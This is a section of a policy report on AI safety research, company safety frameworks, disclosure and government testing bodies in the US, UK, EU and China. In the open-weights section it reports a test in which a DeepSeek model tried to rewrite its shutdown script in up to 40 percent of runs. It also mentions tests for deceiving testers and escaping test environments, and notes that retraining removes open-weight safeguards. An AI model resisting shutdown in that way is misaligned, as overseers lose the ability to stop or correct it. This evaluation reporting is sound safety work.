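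### Frontier safety research in China

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) gives a narrower count, for China alone. It included safety papers and preprints on large models, and on AI models for science, if Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It left out papers on smaller models and on security topics such as protecting a model's weights from theft.

That report found an average of six papers a month in 2023, rising to nearly 15 in the half-year to May 2024. The 2026 edition counted 57 in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Monthly output therefore rose more than ninefold in under three years. The recent figures are for single months, which conference deadlines can distort, but timing alone cannot explain a rise this large.

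Estimates of China's safety research depend heavily on the definition used. Concordia AI's fifteen papers a month come to 180 a year, while ETO's figures imply about 2,100 Chinese safety articles in 2024, more than ten times as many. The sources and rules of inclusion differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that only a small part of what ETO counts as Chinese safety research dealt with the most advanced models. The same may be true of American research. Concordia AI counts only Chinese papers, so its figures don't show whether China specialises more or less in frontier safety than the United States.

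Concordia AI also lists the groups that do the most work. It named 11 in 2024 and 28 in 2026, of which 20 were at universities. To qualify in 2024, a group needed at least one senior researcher who had guided three frontier safety papers. With nearly four times as many papers a month, more groups will pass any such fixed threshold, so the longer list mostly reflects the growth in papers. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten.

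The 2024 report described research on alignment, making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and tests for misuse in biology and chemistry. Researchers at Tianjin University had built a test for power-seeking and self-awareness in models. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark combined ordinary tests of harmlessness with tests of Chinese values such as harmony. The report included little research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly because much of it used models too small to count under Concordia AI's rule.

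By 2026, the subjects of Chinese safety research had changed with the technology. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, highlighted new papers on interpretability and the security of agents. *AI Safety in China #26* reported that after the autonomous agent OpenClaw caused alarm in China, Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group published a security framework for it, and the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced an auditing tool. This quick response is a better sign of capacity than the number of papers, because it shows that Chinese researchers can turn to a new danger when one appears.

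Some of this research is hard to assign to a single country. Concordia AI's 2024 list of Chinese groups included a team at Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company. Concordia left ByteDance Research off its map of Chinese locations because the people who had done the relevant work were in the United States.

### Staff, training and money

Estimates of headcount are rougher than counts of papers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research. He added up the staff of individual organisations, most of them American or British. This method easily misses a professor in Beijing or Munich who works on safety among other things, so the figures can't be used to compare regions fairly.

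ETO's 56,000 articles come to more than 9,000 a year, far more than the estimated 600 people could write. Most of the authors must work on safety only part of the time, or on subjects such as fairness that McAleese's list largely leaves out.

Chinese companies have been slow to create dedicated teams. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced a department for alignment and preparedness, the first at a Chinese frontier laboratory, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). However, a ByteDance team for responsible AI was already on Concordia AI's list in 2024. The new department's work will include safer agents, alignment training and the prevention of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026) reported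 that the department was looking for ten researchers worldwide. Ten is few for a company of ByteDance's size, and some of them may not work in China, since Seed also has laboratories in Singapore and the United States.

In the United States and Britain, fellowships such as MATS pair newcomers to safety research with experienced researchers for a few months, and many fellows go on to work at companies or independent research groups. Philanthropy pays for much of this. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025.

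The British government also funds research directly. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. The institute manages the project, but only part of the money is British. The backers included the Canadian government's safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

Independent researchers in China have much less support. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that they had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to move into. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. One percent of that research money, 146 million yuan or roughly $20 million, would pay for a good deal of safety work. But charity statistics don't show how much, if any, went to AI safety, so they can't confirm or refute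 Corvino's account.

Foreign money can't easily fill the gap. Chinese law requires overseas nonprofits to open a registered office or work through a Chinese partner, and funds for any temporary project must go into the partner's bank account. Corvino argues that such rules, and the way Chinese charity works, favour research inside established institutions. Universities dominate Concordia AI's list, which supports his argument.

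Corvino's phrase applies to independent researchers. Charity figures leave out the budgets of university groups and state-backed laboratories, so the shortage affects who is free to criticise more than how many papers are published. A professor can publish a new training method on a university salary, but an organisation like METR, which can publish findings that developers dislike, needs funders who don't depend on those developers or on the state.

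Headcount may also become a poorer measure everywhere. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company's experiment in automating safety research showed "very early and tentative signs" that AI can do AI research (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*). If this works at scale, the amount of safety research a country can do will depend more on its computing power and less on how many trained people it has. Automation could then widen the lead of the United States, which has far more computing power than China, if its companies use that power for safety.

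### Resignations and dismissals

Several safety staff left Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known American developers, in the autumn of 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reported that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

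On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

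The two accounts don't entirely contradict each other. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing work that makes a model safer, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens other staff. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders can't judge who was right.

The three people OpenAI dismissed are a tiny fraction of the field, and if they move to another American organisation, the national headcount won't change. The greater harm may be to those who stayed. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If they are right, OpenAI could learn less from its safety researchers even if it employs as many as before.

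Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, went further on 8 October, when he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which urged safety-minded employees to quit. Others have chosen to stay. Evan Hubinger still leads alignment science at Anthropic even though, according to the Center for AI Safety, he puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

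Safety researchers might leave an AI company because a respected safety team can lend credibility to a company that ignores its advice, and because outsiders can publish what they like. The argument for staying is that only insiders can examine a model before its release, change how the company trains it, or object to a launch in time to stop it. Insiders also usually have more computing power. Which argument is stronger depends on how often managers listen, which may differ between companies.

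If many safety researchers left AI companies, the United States would be hurt most, because so much of its expertise on the most advanced models is concentrated in a few of them. Britain has a smaller version of the same weakness because of Google DeepMind. China would lose less, since most of its leading safety groups are at universities, but this also means fewer of its researchers could stop a dangerous model before launch. Chinese companies have seen no comparable public resignations, but this is weak evidence that their safety staff are content, because they have fewer of them and publicly denouncing a national champion would be riskier.

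## Safety practice and disclosure inside AI companies

Safety research reduces danger only if developers use it on their own models. A careful developer decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to release, tests a new model for them, adds safeguards, decides whether to go ahead, and publishes what it found. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest source on how companies handle these steps. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu (called Z.ai abroad), using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

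### Pledges and risk thresholds

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies promised to decide which risks would be unacceptable, plan what they would do if a model came close to posing them, and publish a safety framework setting this out. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw such promises as a way to build an informal international consensus among companies, but not as a replacement for regulation.

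The pledge that seventeen Chinese companies signed that December closely resembles the Seoul text. Both are voluntary, and in both, companies promise to attack their own models in search of severe threats (red-teaming) and to be open about what the models can and cannot do.

Signing a safety commitment did not reliably predict whether a company would publish a safety framework. Zhipu and Mistral signed in Seoul, and Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge, but none of the four had published a framework by June 2026. All five American-owned companies in the index had published one. One of the index's reviewers dismissed the signed commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

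The existing frameworks vary in quality. The reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed. They praised Meta's account of how harm might come about but thought it weak on chemical and biological risks. They found few numerical thresholds in any of the frameworks. A limit such as "substantial help to a novice making a biological weapon" lets a company decide what counts as substantial after it has seen the results. A numerical limit might rule out release if novices with the model succeed twice as often as novices without it. Outsiders could check whether a company had kept to such a limit, though a badly chosen number could give false comfort.

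### Testing

A model may be able to do more than it will do when a tester simply asks. Developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with requests the public version would refuse, and give them software tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all document such tests, work with outside testers, and pay people who find weaknesses. Two of the reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, which included no data on whether its model could carry out AI research.

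Even the leading companies leave a lot out. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on the model under review. Such a trial gives a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in, to people with and without the model and compares how well they do. It is the most direct way to measure how much the model would help an attacker. Independent checks are also rare. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which would have exposed its own staff and systems first if the model had been dangerous.

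The reviewers found little to assess at Mistral or the three Chinese companies, but these companies may still test their models. The newsletter ChinAI describes safety evaluations by CAICT, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government, which covered 15 models from three companies in July 2025. CAICT's tests have identified high risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results are anonymous, so customers may not know that a model failed even when its developer does.

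### Safeguards and open weights

Some safeguards are part of the model. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or can keep dangerous material out of its training data, and both methods affect the numbers that make up the model's weights. Other safeguards are separate programs on the company's servers. When someone uses a chatbot, one filter may check the request before the model receives it, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. The company can also watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts.

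When a person downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computer, their requests don't pass through the company's filters, and the company can't see them. Training the model to refuse is also a weaker protection, because a user can train it further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. In its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI warned that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

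In a November 2026 test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of runs with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*. People who download the model get it without those guardrails.

This problem affects China most, since its leading models are mostly open and America's are not. A Chinese company that took as much care as an American one would still have fewer ways to protect the public after release. The stakes have also risen as open models have improved. In June 2026 Axios reported that GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work.

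Open weights have safety benefits beyond letting outside researchers examine a model. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own computers without sending private data to anyone. DeepSeek also argues that people defending computer networks can use an open model locally and that outsiders can build new safety tools for it. These benefits are greatest for models that pose little danger, so the case for openness weakens as models become more capable of harm.

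Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has tried a safeguard that remains in place when a model's weights are shared. Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that the company limited the cybersecurity data used to train its Hy4 model, to reduce the risk of misuse. Users can't unlock knowledge that the model never acquired, but a determined user could add it through further training. The missing knowledge also makes the model less useful to defenders.

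### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights, so a model that is safe enough behind filters may still be refused approval for release of its weights. Liu reports that every model DeepSeek proposes to open must be tested without the server's guardrails. The tests cover cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

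The company then compares the model in each area with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. It uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Comparison with the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
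| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety below the red lines |

Classifying each area separately is sensible because a model with mediocre overall scores could still be the best available at planning a cyberattack, for example. The policy also distinguishes a model's ability to deceive people from its tendency to do so, and DeepSeek tests for both.

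The weakness of the tiers is that they are relative. If another company has published an open model that gives real help with biological weapons, and DeepSeek's next model is slightly worse at biology, that model is in L1 for that area and doesn't need the committee's approval. Releasing a weaker model often adds little risk, because an attacker would choose the stronger one anyway, but the weaker model might be cheaper to run or easier to retrain. And if several developers measure themselves against one another, each release makes the next one look more acceptable. The standard assessment could still catch a dangerous L1 model if it is strict enough.

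The top tier, L3, may also rarely apply. If Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, most of DeepSeek's models should be rated L1 or L2. DeepSeek would receive an L3 rating only if it caught up with the American frontier in at least one dangerous area.

### Who decides

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global, and the company may invite outside experts. DeepSeek's policy also keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases. This should make it harder for a product manager to soften a bad result, although the product team is still represented on the committee.

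American companies have similar weaknesses at this step. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI's names nobody with the authority to decide. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement. Anthropic has the clearest arrangement of the nine, with a Responsible Scaling Officer and provision for outside checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

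In every case, the company that will profit from the release makes the final decision. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in April 2026, described OpenAI as "a private company grading its own homework" and made the same criticism of the other frontier developers. DeepSeek also makes its own decision, but it has a named committee responsible for approving or rejecting releases, which is more than the reviewers found at Google DeepMind or xAI.

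### What Chinese companies publish

In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The firm reviewed 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine releases, or 1.1 percent, had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

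Antipov's (2026) Russian summary in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* gives more detail. Results for sixteen models came after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. For an open model, a result six weeks after launch can warn users but can't prevent the release. The content was often limited too. Only four of the nine results available at launch described how the model behaved, and only three documents covered its ability to help with cyberattacks or biological harm.

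The figure of 3.6 percent (31 of 857 releases) may make Chinese practice look worse than it is, because small models count as much as large ones. The nine companies averaged 95 releases each, or more than one a month. No company trains new frontier models that often, so most of the releases must be smaller models, specialised models or updates, many of which need little testing for catastrophic risks. If only 100 of the releases were flagship models and all 31 results were for those models, 31 percent of flagships would have a published result. The count also goes back to 2021, before it was common for developers anywhere to publish such tests.

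Small and old models don't account for all the missing results. SemiAnalysis found no published results for 93 percent of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and are mostly recent. Some reasoning models are small, but 93 percent is still a high proportion for the type of model that is advancing fastest.

The count covers only what companies published, so it leaves out private tests. It would not include DeepSeek's reported 2025 risk evaluation or an anonymous CAICT result.

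No one appears to have done the same count for American and European developers, so we can't conclude from this one that Chinese companies disclose less. American companies also release many small models, and many of those would probably lack a safety result under the same rules. Other studies of disclosure measure different things. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for instance, covers a single company and includes topics such as the personal data its services collect. A fair comparison would apply SemiAnalysis's rules to all three regions and report flagship models separately.

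Tencent's Hy4 illustrates both the recent improvement and its limits. Tencent (2026) announced the model on 4 November and promised to publish its weights and system cards "in the coming days", with a focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. The cards would cover two subjects that most of the documents in SemiAnalysis's count left out. But Tencent announced the model before publishing them, and it had already opened the weights of a preview version on 28 August, almost ten weeks earlier. Anyone worried about misuse would have wanted to read about the risks before then.

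DeepSeek has promised that its future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. It relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and hasn't promised to release the full analysis behind an L3 decision, so readers will learn that the company found a margin of safety but possibly not how wide it was.

### The grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies across the three regions. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F against absolute standards, with each expert grading the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades.

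| Company | Home | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom (American parent) | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
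| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

(The index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its score is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade.)

The three Chinese companies average 0.74. The four American companies average 1.73 without Google DeepMind and 1.78 with it. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as wide as the gap between the two national averages, and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. Knowing which American company made a model is therefore a better guide to the developer's safety practices than knowing only that the model is American.

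Mistral ranked last, although the European Union has the strictest AI law of the three regions. The reviewers' reasons were specific to the company. It had no published framework, it did badly on safety benchmarks, and its leaders tended to play down the risks of frontier AI and sometimes dismissed them. European law could still improve Mistral's practices, because important deadlines had yet to arrive when the reviewers graded the companies. The law also covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so European law may so far have affected these companies more than Mistral.

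### Objections to the index

The institute admits that it can't easily separate poor practice from poor disclosure, because it relies mostly on public information. This seems to matter a great deal, since the four companies that didn't answer its survey also have the four lowest scores. They may have had little to report, or they may have lost marks for work that they do but didn't disclose. The institute would also miss documents that a company files only with a regulator, which is a particular problem in assessing Chinese companies.

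The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The reviewers then concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected that regulation rather than the companies' own leadership in safety. That distinction might not matter to someone who wants to know how safe a model is.

Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute's views. Companies gain credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement it organised, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A developer could reject that statement and still test its models thoroughly. One of the six areas is existential safety, in which no company got more than a D+. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival will think one-sixth is too much weight for this area, and those who fear it most may think it is too little.

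The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' discretion. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, one works in China, and none is based in the European Union. The 0.14-point difference between DeepSeek and Mistral is small enough that it could easily be due to who was on the panel.

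The choice of companies limits what readers can conclude about countries from the index. The index includes three of the nine Chinese developers that SemiAnalysis counted and leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot. It includes only one company from the European Union. DeepSeek didn't have a model in the top ten when the institute chose the companies, but the institute kept it in because the company was still investing in advanced research.

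These objections weaken the exact ranking more than the broad pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks, detailed test results and outside evaluations. As of June, Mistral and the Chinese companies had published much less. They would need to have done a large amount of unpublished safety work to match the other three, though a moderate amount could make the real difference smaller than the grades suggest.

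### Compliance and signs of change in China

The index's reviewers criticised Chinese companies for leaving safety to the government. They described full deference to official guidance as "complete passivity" towards the risks of highly advanced AI. On this view, Chinese firms do little more for safety than the regulator requires.

That would explain much of SemiAnalysis's result. Chinese rules mainly cover applications, content and the behaviour of AI agents. In September 2026 a national standards committee published a new safety framework that mentions models improving themselves, deceiving their testers and escaping from isolated test environments. Antipov notes that it sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models, and that developers don't yet have to test those models for dangerous capabilities. A company that does only what the rules require would have little reason to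 publish a test for biological weapons risks.

Compliance can still produce safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), China's binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting give its firms stronger basic accountability than Western firms on some indicators. A legal duty also remains in force when management changes, which a voluntary promise may not. Four of the American-owned companies have already weakened their promises to pause.

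In the last three months of 2026, several Chinese companies went further than these rules seem to require. ByteDance announced its department for alignment and preparedness in October, Tencent limited Hy4's training data and promised its system card in November, and DeepSeek published its policy in December. Earlier, the reviewers had credited Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendencies towards misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers, and Zhipu with building some of its safety research into its products.

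DeepSeek's policy is the strongest of these signs because it could work against the company's interests. DeepSeek built its reputation on open models, and the policy would have it withhold the weights of its best ones if they came too close to a red line. Parts of the policy look like compliance, though. China's 2023 trial rules on ethics reviews in science and technology already call for committees with at least seven members, the same minimum DeepSeek adopted. The policy also appeared about a week after Concordia AI published its finding on the shutdown script, so outside criticism may have influenced the timing.

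Motives matter less if the new practices last. American companies now write frameworks partly because California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but that doesn't make the frameworks worthless. It matters more whether DeepSeek will follow its policy when doing so hurts its business. The first useful evidence will come when it has an L2 or L3 model ready and a competitor has just released the weights of a similar one.

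## Government bodies that test AI models

The United States, Britain, the European Union and China all have public bodies that can test AI models, but their powers differ greatly. The table compares the main bodies on five questions. China has two rows because its regulator and its best-known state testing institute do different jobs.

| Body | Legal basis | Staff and budget | Access before release | What it tests for | When a model fails |
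|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | No statute of its own | $10 million a year | Voluntary | Cyberattack, biology, general capability | No set consequence |
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | About $80 million a year | Voluntary | Cyberattack, biology, strength of safeguards | Advice to the developer |
| European Union: AI Office | AI Act | More than 140 staff planned, for all its tasks | Documents, but no routine testing | Weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, loss of control | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines |
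| China: Cyberspace Administration | 2023 rules on generative AI | Not published | Mandatory for services offered to the Chinese public | Mostly the content of answers | No legal launch |
| China: CAICT | Research institute under the industry ministry | Not published | Voluntary | False answers, coding, agents; frontier risks added in 2026 | Usually an anonymous published result |

### The American center

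President Biden's administration set up the American testing body, and President Trump's has renamed it twice. It was called CAISI when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an order to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch, which the new name matches.

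The center is part of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, an administration can redirect or close the center, much as Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment with a memo.

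The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Commerce Department hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute is now also its acting director.

By August the center had stopped publishing its assessments, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Until the center publishes its assessments again, outsiders can't compare them with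 other tests to see whether findings have been softened.

### The June 2026 executive order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a separate way for the government to see models early. The text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence of steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
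2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

The 30 days of access end when the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. Summaries of the order, such as the law firm King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, often describe this as access 30 days before public release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run a large set of automated tests, but it leaves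 little time for a trial with human volunteers or for the developer to retrain a model that does badly.

The order's tests cover only cyberattack, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISSI has no role of its own, because the order involves the Commerce Department only as one of several bodies to consult. The NSA is a sensible choice for these tests because it knows far more about cyberattack than a small civilian office could. But it has no comparable record in biology or in studying how models behave when they try to avoid oversight.

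Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the scheme to a mandatory one that Biden created and Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own safety tests. Trump's order lets the government run its own tests, which is more valuable, but only if the company agrees.

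An official said in August that the administration had completed the detailed framework for the scheme (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). A month later, the White House had still not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also found that many details were confidential.

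Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework. The public could safely know which companies have joined and what the government will do if a model does badly.

On 29 September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't explained how it will check that the companies comply.

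### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its institute in 2023. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year if the Associated Press's ratio is right, which makes it the best-funded specialist testing body whose spending is public. Its staff test models for skills that could help someone attack computer networks or make biological weapons. They also research "safety cases", which are structured arguments by a developer that a model is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

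In November 2026, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute in *Guardrails for growth* as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but stressed that it is not a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, and the committee pointed out that this doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

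The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, several of which directly concern testing. For example, it said Britain has no legal power to see models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to restrict or halt a model's use. Its MPs come from three parties, which gives their criticism some weight, but the government doesn't have to accept their recommendations.

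Companies that give access voluntarily get free testing from specialists, some of whom have access to government secrets about weapons, so they have a reason to share more than the minimum. A legal duty might weaken that incentive, because companies may then let their lawyers decide what to hand over. But voluntary access is least reliable when it matters most, because a company that expects a bad result has the strongest reason to delay or refuse.

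A British law could give the institute more power over some companies than others. The committee noted that firms in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Britain can set conditions for selling a model to British customers, but it couldn't easily make a company in Hangzhou submit for testing a model it had never offered in Britain. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would find a British law much harder to avoid.

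### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules began to apply to developers in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks and protect the weights from theft. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act also send the office a report on the model's safety. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

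A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it can miss efficient models. The number of operations needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported using 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, its leading model at the end of 2024:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

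DeepSeek's V3 reached only a third of the threshold, although it was one of the strongest open models in the world when DeepSeek released it. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the list if it judges the model equally capable, but someone in the office first has to notice the model and argue for adding it.

If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents from the developer. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using the developer's interface or even the model's source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other body in the table has such a wide range of written powers over the most capable models.

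However, a company doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model, so the office might have to investigate a model that millions of people already use. Its staff are also stretched. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 people, but only one of the five units dealt mainly with the safety of advanced models. The others covered areas such as robotics, innovation policy and general compliance. In 2025 the office sought outside contractors for about €9 million of technical help with safety testing, which suggests it didn't expect to have all the skills among its own staff.

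In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the office's powers over general-purpose models. Developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 do get extra time, until August 2027, to make it comply.

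### China's spread of institutions

China has no single equivalent of the British institute. To observers abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) looks most like one. Chinese experts launched it in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and doesn't test models itself. It links existing institutions, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University.

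Even that diplomatic role may be passing to another organisation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, would replace the association as China's main channel abroad. China's latest safety framework partly supports this prediction, because its section on international cooperation names the new organisation as a leading platform.

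The practical work happens elsewhere:

- *The Cyberspace Administration of China* regulates online content and decides which AI services may open to the public.
- *TC260*, a national standards committee, writes the technical requirements and works under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance.
- *CAICT*, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models and publishes benchmarks.
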